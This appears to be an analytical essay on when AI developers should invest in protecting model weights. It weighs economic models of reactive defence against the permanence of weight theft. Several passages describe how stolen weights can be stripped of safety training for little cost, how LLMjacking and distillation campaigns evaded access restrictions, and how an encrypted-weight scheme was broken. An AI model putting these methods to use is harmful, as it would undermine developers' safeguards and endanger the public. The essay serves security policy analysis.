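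This seriously challenges the case for waiting, because hospitals meet its main conditions fairly well. They usually survive breaches. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compared breached hospitals with others over time and found no significant link between a breach and a hospital's productivity. Hospitals also always have new patient records to protect. If reacting worked as well as planning ahead, we might expect to see that in hospitals.

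Johnson thinks the argument for observing attacks first leaves out what an organisation learns when it tries to prevent breaches, since it has to search for its own weak points. In the models, the defender learns only from attacks or the passing of time. A defender who could learn just as much by testing its own systems would have less reason to wait.

Still, the study doesn't show that any particular hospital would have had fewer breaches if it had invested earlier. Hospitals that invest in response to a breach may have had worse security to begin with. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection and controlled for size and other characteristics, but no such correction is perfect. They also found that the benefit of proactive investment nearly disappeared where the law pressured organisations to invest. Their estimates imply a failure rate about 1% lower per unit there, instead of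 4%. One explanation is that organisations learn more when they choose their own defences than when they buy products to satisfy a rule. Another is that well-run organisations both invest voluntarily and have fewer breaches for other reasons.

Hospitals may also have responded poorly to breaches. The defender in Barth and colleagues' model records every attack and steadily shifts its budget, and a hospital that buys one new product after a breach isn't doing that. So the study is stronger evidence against waiting as organisations practise it than against waiting as the models describe it.

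Many organisations hardly react to a breach. *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) used the UK government's breach surveys from 2018 to 2020, which asked firms what they had done after their most disruptive breach of the year. Only about 30 of the 722 firms (4%) had increased their security spending. Most of the breaches cost little, typically around £1,000, so firms often had little reason to spend more. The odds of raising spending rose by about 27% with each step up a 12-step cost scale, which ran from under £100 to £5 million or more, though this estimate is rough because so few firms raised spending.

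The ransomware victims studied by Hajizada and colleagues had suffered much worse attacks, and they did add more security products than similar firms. Together, the two studies suggest that firms need a painful loss before they spend more. This weakens the case for waiting, which depends on the defender learning what it needs to know from small losses before a large one.

Waiting can also make it harder to notice when it is time to act. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management* simulates organisations that invest only after the number, severity or cost of incidents passes a set level. In the simulation, waiting delayed the development of their ability to respond, and could also trap managers in a loop that left them blind to the risks. For example, an organisation with poor monitoring may detect too few incidents to reach the level that would lead it to pay for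 better monitoring.

Early spending may not be enough to prevent a breach. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 companies listed in the US over eight years and found that investment in security measures may not prevent breaches unless people in the company are also more aware of the threats. It also found that investment and breaches affect each other, which makes it hard to tell from company records whether investing early works better than waiting for a breach.

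### Conditions the models share

The three models have different settings and different mathematics, but each contains some version of the four assumptions behind breach-driven learning.

| Condition | Gordon and colleagues | Böhme and Moore | Barth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early loss is affordable | At most $200,000 for a month's delay | 2.5% of the asset's value per attack | No single attack is catastrophic |
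| Waiting teaches the defender something | The size of the threat is clear after a month | Each attack exposes the weakest link | The defender sees every attack path |
| The defender can still act on it | The consultancy is available next month at the same fee | The defender can add defences each round | The defender can move its budget without penalty |
| Enough is left to protect | 11 of the 12 months | The asset, in later rounds | Many more rounds |

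Improving one of these conditions doesn't necessarily make up for failing another. A defender who learns exactly how an attacker got in gains little if the right defence takes years to build, or if the attacker has already taken everything of value.

The table covers only the defender's own interests. Gordon told Congress that a firm pays the whole cost of its security but receives only part of the benefit, because weak security at one firm can harm others. Waiting may therefore be best for a company's profits even when everyone else would be better off if it invested now. This gap between private and public interests could be especially wide when the loss is a frontier model's weights.

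A developer can use different policies for different assets. Barth and colleagues recommend a reactive approach only for parts of an organisation where losses are not catastrophic and the budget can be reallocated freely. An AI company has many such assets. If criminals break into some customers' accounts or send staff fake invoices, the company can repair most of the damage, study what happened and improve its defences. Spending heavily in advance to protect these assets against every conceivable attack would probably waste money. The company could spend the savings on protecting its weights, for which the case for waiting is much weaker if a first theft leaves little to protect.

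## Can stolen weights be recovered, revoked or made useless?

A theft of weights would matter less if the developer could cancel the stolen copy. Victims of ordinary breaches often do something similar, as when a bank replaces a stolen card number or a company makes its staff change their passwords. These remedies work because the thief still depends on a system that somebody else controls.

| Stolen asset | What the thief still depends on | What the victim can do afterwards |
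|---|---|---|
| Payment card number | The issuer, which approves each payment | Cancel the number and issue a new one |
| Password or access key | A system that accepts it | Replace it, so that the system rejects the old one |
| Knowledge of a software flaw | Machines that still run the flawed version | Patch the machines |
| Model weights | Chips, electricity and software from any source | Nothing that changes the thief's copy |

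Companies can sometimes even freeze stolen cryptocurrency, because the thief has to move it through a shared ledger.

Stolen weights work on any suitable machine, even one with no internet connection, and the thief doesn't need the developer's approval. Changing passwords and patching the flaw that let the thief in protects the developer's other files, but the stolen copy keeps working. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with published weights, since nobody can recall the copies and the developer can't push a fix to them. They write that stolen weights would carry similar risks, possibly with no safeguards at all.

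In October 2026, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains AI models for other businesses. They first used stolen internal credentials and later got in through an outside cloud provider, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. According to 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), they gained access to a few customers' secret keys, fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights. The article describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to AI models and leave the victim with the bill. Fireworks made the stolen credentials worthless to a reseller by revoking and replacing them, but it can't do the same for the weights if the criminals kept a copy.

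Stolen model weights can't be reissued, and neither can a patient's medical history or an engineering design. A developer has fewer remedies than a bank, and some work only if the developer prepared them before the theft.

### Remedies that act after a theft

If stolen weights appear on a public website, the developer can ask the site to remove them. The best recent test of this remedy came on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Within hours, people had copied it across GitHub, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic used copyright requests to get more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming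 languages, which kept it available. The takedown also affected copies of a repository that Anthropic had published deliberately, according to ForkLog.

Takedowns might work somewhat better against frontier weights, because fewer people can store and share them. The leaked code came in a 59.8-megabyte file (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*), whereas frontier weights run to terabytes. However, a thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to post it, so there would be nothing to take down.

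The legal basis for a takedown may also be weak. Meta's Llama takedowns in 2023 relied on copyright, and GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* explains that the process covers only copyrighted material. If the user who posted the material objects, GitHub restores it within 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. The law firm Venable's guide *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) warns that US copyright doesn't protect code written by an AI system. A thief could argue that weights have no human author either, since an automated training process calculates them.

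Trade secret law doesn't require a human author, but it protects information only while it stays secret. Venable therefore advises companies to limit the spread of leaked material, protect whatever secrecy remains and preserve evidence for a lawsuit. A court can then issue an injunction against using or distributing the material.

Injunctions work best against a business that has customers and property within the court's reach. A court could order a rival that openly sold a service built on stolen weights to shut it down and pay damages, which might restore most of the developer's commercial position. The court could also order the rival to delete the weights, but neither the court nor the developer could be sure that no other copy existed.

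Criminal prosecution has similar limits. Police can seize computers and prosecutors can send a thief to prison, which may discourage others. If they catch the thief before the weights have spread, they might recover every copy. They have little chance of recovering the weights from a foreign intelligence agency that holds them in its own country.

Governments can respond to a theft by another government with sanctions or diplomatic pressure. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for AI security research and policy, the US government had made no clear public commitment as of July 2026 about how it would respond to a theft of weights. The agenda says the government can usually identify who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. It recommends that the government decide on its responses in advance,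 because a threat can't deter a theft that has already happened.

Export controls target the computing power that a thief needs to run the model. The United States, for example, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls can limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief runs at once and how much further training the thief can do. These limits matter most if the thief wants to serve millions of customers or run thousands of copies as automated researchers, and much less if a few copies are enough to do harm, for instance by helping to plan a cyberattack. Even a modest supply of chips can do a lot of work, because running a model costs so little by RAND's estimate.

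Export controls also take time to work. A government can tighten them after a theft, but the thief may already own enough chips or be able to rent them in another country. The stolen file doesn't deteriorate, so a thief who lacks the chips can wait until they are cheaper or easier to get.

### Remedies that must be in place before a theft

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner adds to the weights to identify a copy later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They encoded when and where a copy was made (for example, which data centre or server) as a 128-bit message. They spread the message across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model, with extra bits to correct errors when reading it. Adding the mark took about a tenth of a second on one AI chip.

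The researchers then fine-tuned the marked model (trained it a little further on new examples), as a thief might. After 1.2 million tokens (very roughly 900,000 words), fewer than 3% of the raw bits had changed, and the error correction recovered the whole message. That is encouraging for a measure that takes so little effort, but it's a small amount of training, and they didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark.

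If the mark survives, the developer can learn which server the copy came from and roughly when the theft happened. That could help it work out which defence failed and could support a lawsuit, but the mark wouldn't stop anyone from running the model.

The developer also needs access to the suspect weights to read the mark. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) develops a different way to prove that one image-generating model derives from another, but it assumes that a court or other verifier can inspect the weights of both. A court might compel a domestic company to hand over its weights, but not a foreign military laboratory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as something researchers need to develop.

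Encryption can do more than a watermark because it can make the stolen file unreadable. If a thief copies encrypted weights and never gets the key, the developer has lost very little. But ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage and in transit over a network. Gekker and colleagues explain that a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and that an attacker who controls the computer at that moment can read them.

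Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that shields data from the rest of the machine. Typically, the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate key server releases the key only after the processor proves that it is genuine and running approved software. The weights then stay inside the protected area while the model runs.

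Encryption makes weights more like payment cards, which can be cancelled after they are stolen. A thief who copies the encrypted file to an unapproved machine needs a key to use it, and the developer can refuse to issue one. But if the thief ever gets a readable copy, they can use the weights without the key.

Major chip makers and cloud companies already sell this technology. Gekker and colleagues think it is useful but aren't convinced it could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. Even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computing inside and accept only a very small set of commands. The complete device is probably several years from production. They cite leading firms' estimates that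 just developing tamper resistance against state-level attackers would take 18 months to four years.

Other designs tie the model to particular chips. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes one that uses tiny physical differences between chips as a fingerprint, so the weights run correctly only on the matching chip. A more radical design builds the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. This could protect copies sent to customers, but training still produces an ordinary digital file first, which the developer would have to guard. A model built into a chip would also be hard to update.

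Disguising the weights without special hardware looks less promising. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack on one such scheme that recovered more than 99% of the original weights.

Gekker and colleagues point out that even if the file were perfectly protected, someone could copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Secure hardware would therefore also have to limit what people can learn from the answers, and nobody yet knows how to do that well for many uses of AI.

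### What the thief can remove and what the thief lacks

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This safety training is stored in the weights, so a thief can remove it by training the model further. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several demonstrations. In one, researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to remove a model's safety training.

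These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may resist better. Researchers are working on methods such as "unlearning", which is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping its useful abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this kind of protection as early-stage and technically demanding. It could also limit the harm from a theft only if the developer applied it before the thief copied the weights.

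Someone who can use a model only through the developer's service can sometimes trick the model into breaking its rules. The developer can then change the model, block the request or close the account. A thief with the weights can make a permanently unrestricted version and give it to others. The developer's usage monitoring runs on the developer's own servers, so it doesn't cover the stolen copy.

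A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't get the whole product. The stolen model stays the same unless the thief improves it, while the developer can keep releasing better versions, which is one reason the theft may matter less over time. The thief also lacks the developer's experience of running models for many users and the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. That software can be exposed too, as some of Anthropic's techniques were in the Claude Code leak. Capable engineers can also write their own, so lacking these things would probably only delay a state or a large company and add expense.

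### Losing exclusivity without losing the file

After a theft, the developer can still run its model, sell access to it and use it to build the next one.

After a theft, the developer can't be confident of regaining the power to stop others from running the model without its permission. It also permanently loses control over how others use the stolen copy. If the developer later discovers that the model can help people make a biological weapon, it can withdraw its own service, but the thief's copy will still work. The exceptions are favourable cases in which courts and police may restore some control, and thefts of encrypted weights alone, which may never have given the thief any. Once someone beyond the reach of courts and police has a readable copy, no remedy available today can reliably undo the loss.

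A developer can lose more of its exclusivity after the first theft. If one government copies the weights and keeps them secret, most of the developer's competitors and most criminals still can't run the model, so the developer has good reason to keep the weights from them.

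## What happens to the case for waiting when the first loss is final?

A developer whose weights have been stolen usually still has something to protect, if only the chance to keep other thieves from getting them. The case for waiting depends on the surviving share, which is the fraction of later value still left to protect after a first theft, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, an asset earns 50 a year for ten years. There is a 30% chance that the threat is real, in which case a thief will rob the asset in the first year unless the owner defends it. Otherwise nobody will ever try. Full defence costs 10 a year and always works. The owner can defend from the start, which costs 100 over the ten years, or wait to see whether a theft happens in the first year.

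Suppose a theft takes only that year's income and the owner notices it. If the threat is real, the owner loses 50 and then pays 90 to defend the asset for the other nine years. If not, the owner pays nothing. Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × (50 + 90) = 42 on average, less than half as much as defending from the start.

If a theft takes all ten years' income, waiting costs 0.3 × 500 = 150 on average. The owner should therefore defend from the start, even though the threat is no more likely than before and the defence costs the same.

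Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the surviving share is s, a theft takes the first year's 50 and a fraction (1 − s) of the later 450, and the owner then pays 90 to protect the rest. The average cost of waiting is:

0.3 × (50 + 450 × (1 − s) + 90) = 177 − 135s

This is less than 100 only if s is above about 0.57, so waiting is cheaper only if more than about 57% of the later value survives the first theft. The formula applies when s is above 0.2. Below that, the remaining value is less than the 90 it would cost to protect, so the owner doesn't protect it and waiting costs 150.

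The threshold also depends on how likely the threat is:

| Chance that the threat is real | Cost of waiting if all later value survives | Cost of waiting if none survives | Surviving share above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 50 | Waiting always pays |
| 20% | 28 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 42 | 150 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 70 | 250 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 112 | 400 | Waiting never pays |

A final loss makes waiting more expensive, but an owner can still reasonably wait if the threat is unlikely enough. If the threat is 10% likely, waiting is cheaper than defending even if a theft would take everything.

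Learning about the threat without suffering a breach is also more valuable when the loss is final. An owner who knew at the start whether the threat was real would defend only when necessary, at an average cost of 0.3 × 100 = 30. If a theft takes one year's income, the owner's best option without this knowledge is to wait, so knowing saves 12. If a theft takes everything, the best option without it is to defend from the start, and knowing saves 70.

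### Letting attackers find the weakest link when the loss is total

The adaptive defender in Böhme and Moore's model does well by letting attackers reveal the weakest link, but the model assumes that the defender can recover from every loss. The asset value and the $25,000 loss stay the same however many attacks have already succeeded, so the asset is in effect restored at the start of every round. A defender that buys no protection and suffers an attack in every round still keeps half of its $50,000 return indefinitely.

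Suppose instead that the first successful attack takes the whole asset, and that the attacker gains what the defender loses. Each attack still costs the attacker between $15,000 and $39,000, but a successful one now yields $1 million instead of $25,000. All 25 attacks are now profitable, up from 11. Blocking 24 of them does not protect the asset, because the attacker will use the one that remains.

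The published returns imply that 11 defences cost $16,500 a round and 12 cost $18,600. These totals fit a pattern in which the first defence costs $1,000 and each further one costs $100 more than the last. If the pattern holds, blocking all 25 costs $55,000 a round, which is more than the asset earns. A defender who values the asset only for its earnings then does best to buy no defences and lose it.

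That result holds only by a narrow margin. With 23 threats instead of 25, the full set of defences would cost $48,300, and the defender should buy all of it at the start. Starting with a few defences and adding more later doesn't make sense in either case, because the defender loses the asset in the same attack that reveals the weakest link.

Partial defence is worth more than this in practice because attackers have limits. If an attacker can spend at most $25,000, 11 defences are enough to protect the whole asset, for $16,500 a round. RAND's security levels rest on a similar idea, that a developer that can't stop a leading state may still be able to keep its weights from criminals.

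### Guarantees that hold only on average

Barth and colleagues' theorem about reactive defenders also assumes the defender gets a second chance. Each point in their attack graph has a fixed reward, which the attacker collects in full on every visit. That roughly fits a shop's database of card numbers, since new customers keep adding to it. But a thief who already has a set of weights gains nothing by copying the same file again.

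The defender in Barth and colleagues' model leaves every route unguarded until somebody uses it, so a thief who goes straight for the weights meets no defence. The guarantee that this defender will catch up with the best fixed defence becomes useful only after the weights are long gone. A cleverer way of reacting wouldn't help much. Barth and colleagues show that no reactive strategy can catch up much faster than theirs in a system where an attacker picks randomly between two routes.

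Reacting to attacks shows a defender what attackers want, but a developer already knows that its weights are an obvious target. Barth and colleagues work out the best defence for a system with only one valuable point, such as a hospital where patient records are worth far more to a thief than staff holiday calendars. The defender finds the set of steps that is easiest to defend and that every attack has to pass through, and spends its whole budget there. It can do this before any attack happens, but only if it knows all the routes in. That is hard for a developer, since RAND listed 38 kinds of attack on weights.

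Barth and colleagues took their proof from online learning, the study of how to make good decisions while still learning from the results. Researchers there usually measure regret, the gap between a learner's total score and the score of a good strategy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) say in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most guarantees in the field assume no single mistake is too harmful. A learner can make some very harmful mistakes and still meet the usual standard, as long as its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

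Plaut and colleagues multiply the scores instead of adding them. Each round's score is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, so the product is the probability of avoiding one in every round. A defender with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 100 rounds has an average score of 99%, but only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

When the first loss is final, a learner can't find out what is safe by trying things. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without trying one.

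They also criticise the common practice of scoring a learner only on whether it is doing as well as possible from where it is now. By that standard, a learner that has ended up in Hell succeeds, because nothing it does there makes any difference. Similarly, a defender can satisfy Barth and colleagues' theorem after losing everything worth protecting.

Both papers on learning address the problem by letting the learner ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, a learner either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of choosing is learnable and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the learner can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. The 2025 paper extends this result to learners that must also earn high rewards.

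These theorems are about AI agents and apply to companies only by analogy. A developer might use outside security experts as its mentor, but it could expect to become only about as safe as their advice would make it. That is probably good enough against ordinary criminals, but it is less reassuring against the most capable states, since RAND's experts disagreed about what would stop them.

### The irreversibility effect

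Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental policy. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry both described what economists now call the irreversibility effect. When one choice is permanent, another can be reversed, and the decision maker expects to learn more, the reversible choice is worth more than a simple comparison of average outcomes suggests.

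The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that its owner could keep or clear for farming. The owner keeps the forest for one period and then learns how valuable it is. If it is very valuable, keeping it for good yields 320 in total, while clearing it in the second period yields 140. If it has little value, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, committing to keep the forest forever is worth 190 on average, while keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 230. Clearing it immediately would give up the chance to decide later.

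In the forest example, waiting keeps the owner's options open because the forest is still standing. Unprotected weights may be stolen while a developer waits, and the developer can't take back the stolen copy. Defending now is therefore often the more flexible choice, because the developer can still cut its security budget later.

Some security spending is irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some environmental damage is permanent, which is a reason to act early. A developer faces the same conflict because it can't recover money spent on specially built facilities, or exclusive control of a model once the weights are stolen.

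In Pindyck's simplest model, a government facing no uncertainty should act once the harm done by each unit of pollution reaches a break-even level. With uncertainty and unrecoverable costs, it should wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by γ ÷ (γ − 1), where γ falls as uncertainty rises. If the harm has no trend but typically moves up or down by about 20% a year, and the government discounts the future at 4% a year, then γ is 2 and the government should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level.

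But the break-even level depends on how long the pollution lasts. At the same discount rate, the level for pollution that never disperses is half that for pollution that disperses at 4% a year. With these figures, the two effects cancel out exactly.

Economists haven't found a general rule for which irreversibility matters more. Pindyck reports that Kolstad found the effect of uncertainty on early emissions to be ambiguous when some of the cost of acting can't be recovered. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the economic irreversibility is often larger. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, although it fails when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

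These findings don't apply directly to weights. Pollution often builds up gradually, so a year's delay in government action may add only one more year's pollution, whereas a thief can take a whole model at once. The permanent loss therefore matters more relative to the cost of defence, at least for models whose theft would do lasting damage.

### Defending first and learning from failed attacks

In the worked example, an owner who defends from the start pays for all ten years. Suppose instead that the owner can cancel the defence after any year and can see failed theft attempts. The owner pays 10 for the first year. If a thief tries and fails, the owner keeps the defence for the other nine years. If nobody tries, the owner cancels it.

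This costs 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37 on average, regardless of how much a theft would take. That is much less than the 100 for a ten-year commitment, and slightly less than even the 42 that waiting costs when a theft takes only one year's income. If a theft would take everything, starting this kind of defence is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real threat is above about 2.4%, compared with 20% if the owner has to commit the full 100 at the start.

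A developer can tighten staff access to weights or block outgoing network traffic, then relax the rules later if they prove unnecessary, but a purpose-built data centre is much harder to undo. The most flexible measures should therefore usually come first. However, they may not be enough against a state, and a facility that takes years to build won't be ready in time if the developer waits too long to start.

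The owner in this example also has to learn whether the threat is real while the defence is working. If only a successful theft would reveal the threat, an owner who defends will never find out whether the defence was needed. At a 15% chance of a real threat, waiting would cost 75 even if the loss were total, which is less than the 100 that ten years of defence would cost. An owner who could see failed attempts would pay only about 24 on average by defending first.

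*Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (Charlier) shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when a decision maker can get new information only by making an irreversible commitment. Charlier's example is the release of genetically modified organisms. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) makes a related argument against delaying the use of AI. If regulators can learn about certain harms only from real use, adopting AI faster lets them find and respond to them sooner.

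It is fair to object that caution has drawbacks. However, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's study, notes that learning from real use is much less helpful if society can't undo the rollout. The same is true of learning from the theft of weights, which can't be recovered. A developer can also study failed attacks and stage its own, so a real theft is unlikely to be its only source of information.

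### When the defender buys nothing

A final loss can remove the reason to wait without leading anyone to invest. In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender facing high uncertainty buys protection only if it can add more in later rounds. Otherwise it buys none, which they call raising "the white flag of surrender". A final loss takes away those later rounds, so it could lead to less security.

How far this applies to a final loss depends on why the defender gives up. In the original model, the defender can tolerate giving up because it still keeps half its return in every round. When the first theft takes everything, the defender loses far more by giving up, so it has a much stronger reason to pay for full protection if it can afford it. It may not be able to, as in the recalculation where all 25 defences cost more than the asset earned. A developer that believes nothing within its budget would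 stop a leading state may decide to spend little on that threat and earn what it can before a theft.

A risk of total loss also makes the future less valuable to the owner. Pindyck describes a model by Narain and Fisher in which a catastrophe could strike at random and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. He writes that such uncertainty has a very limited effect, equivalent to a higher discount rate.

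An asset that earns $50,000 a year forever is worth $1 million at a 5% discount rate. A 5% chance each year of losing it permanently cuts its value to $500,000. The owner should pay up to $25,000 a year to remove that risk. This is the expected annual loss, 5% of $500,000, with no extra premium for permanence.

The owner also has no financial reason to count harm to other people. In the worked example, if the chance of a real threat is 10% and a theft would take everything, waiting costs the owner 50 on average and defending costs 100. If the theft would also do more than 500 of damage to others, society would be better off if the owner defended, but the owner would still save money on average by waiting.

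## Do stolen weights lose value fast enough to give a second chance?

The best argument for waiting is that AI models go out of date quickly. A stolen copy keeps working, but developers release better models every few months. On this view, a theft exposes one generation of the developer's work. The developer finds out how the thief got in and protects the next generation better.

How fast stolen weights lose value depends on what the thief wants them for. They have commercial value if the thief can sell access to the model, or use it instead of paying for another. They have strategic value if they put a government or company ahead of its rivals. They give the thief a capacity for harm if, for instance, the model can carry out cyberattacks. Newer models reduce the commercial value very quickly, the strategic value more slowly, and the capacity for harm perhaps hardly at all.

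### Falling prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI measured the "price of thought", or what it costs an AI model to reach a particular test score. The researchers found the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, at different times over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

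In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. A thief who wanted to sell access to a stolen model would hope for a share of that premium, and so would have to make money from the theft quickly.

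The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly, though the exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some performance levels. At 5-fold, the price drops by 80% in a year, so someone selling access to a stolen model would soon be competing with much cheaper models, including the victim's own. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, similarly thinks that open models are less of a threat than they appear, partly because frontier developers keep making each level of performance cheaper to run.

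Falling prices don't make a model less dangerous, though. If a model can help with a cyberattack, a lower price lets more people afford that help.

### How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

The strategic value of stolen weights depends on what the thief could use instead. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a stolen model gives its holder a lead only until open-weight models catch up. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

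Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long open-weight models take to reach the scores of closed ones. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead matched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models of similar ability.

Other estimates cover only cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on specific tasks and simulated networks, as reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and rated each model by how long a person would need to do the tasks it could complete, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent estimate,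 in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 on a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General | 3 months (7 index points) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General | 4 months (8 index points) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
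| AISI, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The methods differ, but all current estimates fall between three and seven months. This is good evidence that a stolen copy of a released model would not stay ahead of free alternatives for long.

A thief could still get a longer lead than the table shows. Tech Jacks Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's findings, notes that the true gap may exceed four months because closed developers have advanced models they haven't published. An intruder inside a developer's systems might take one of these unpublished models.

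The gap in ability also looks larger when measured in points than in months. The best models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an 8-point gap is worth about seven months of progress rather than four. Both figures could be right if closed models have recently improved faster than usual. The gap briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

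### A lead of 6, 12 or 18 months

Suppose a thief copies the best closed model, and both closed and open-weight models keep improving by 14 index points a year. If open-weight models are six months behind, the stolen model starts 7 points ahead of them and loses a little over a point of that lead each month. The table also shows how far the price of matching the stolen model's performance falls if it drops 13-fold a year.

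| Time since the theft | Price of the same performance | Lead if the lag is 6 months | Lead if the lag is 12 months | Lead if the lag is 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the theft | 100% | 7 points | 14 points | 21 points |
| 6 months | 28% | 0 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 months | 8% | 0 | 0 | 7 points |
| 18 months | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A six-month lag is close to current estimates. Twelve months is a cautious upper figure, since WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that the International AI Safety Report puts open-weight models less than a year behind. The lag would reach 18 months only if recent trends reversed, for example if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models.

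A longer lag helps the thief because the stolen model both starts further ahead and stays ahead for longer. Tripling the lag from 6 to 18 months therefore makes the total advantage over time nine times as large.

Suppose that sole control of the developer's newest model is worth the same amount every month for five years. A theft destroys all of that value at first, then less and less as the stolen model's lead shrinks to nothing. In total, the developer loses half the lag's worth of value, which is 3, 6 or 9 months out of 60. That leaves 95%, 90% or 85% of the value, far above the 57% at which waiting became worthwhile in the earlier example.

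On these assumptions, the objection succeeds and the developer gets a second chance. But the calculation assumes that the thief steals only once and gains nothing lasting from using the model. It also treats every month as equally valuable and counts only harm to the developer.

### What rivals gain without stealing weights

A theft also matters less if rivals can get much of what they want by other means. The main one is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the core of those companies' development strategy. The agencies write that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American models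 over millions of exchanges, and that this made developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

According to the advisory, the companies got around American developers' regional restrictions by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. Some collected the models' written reasoning as well as their final answers. Moonshot AI, for example, took a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

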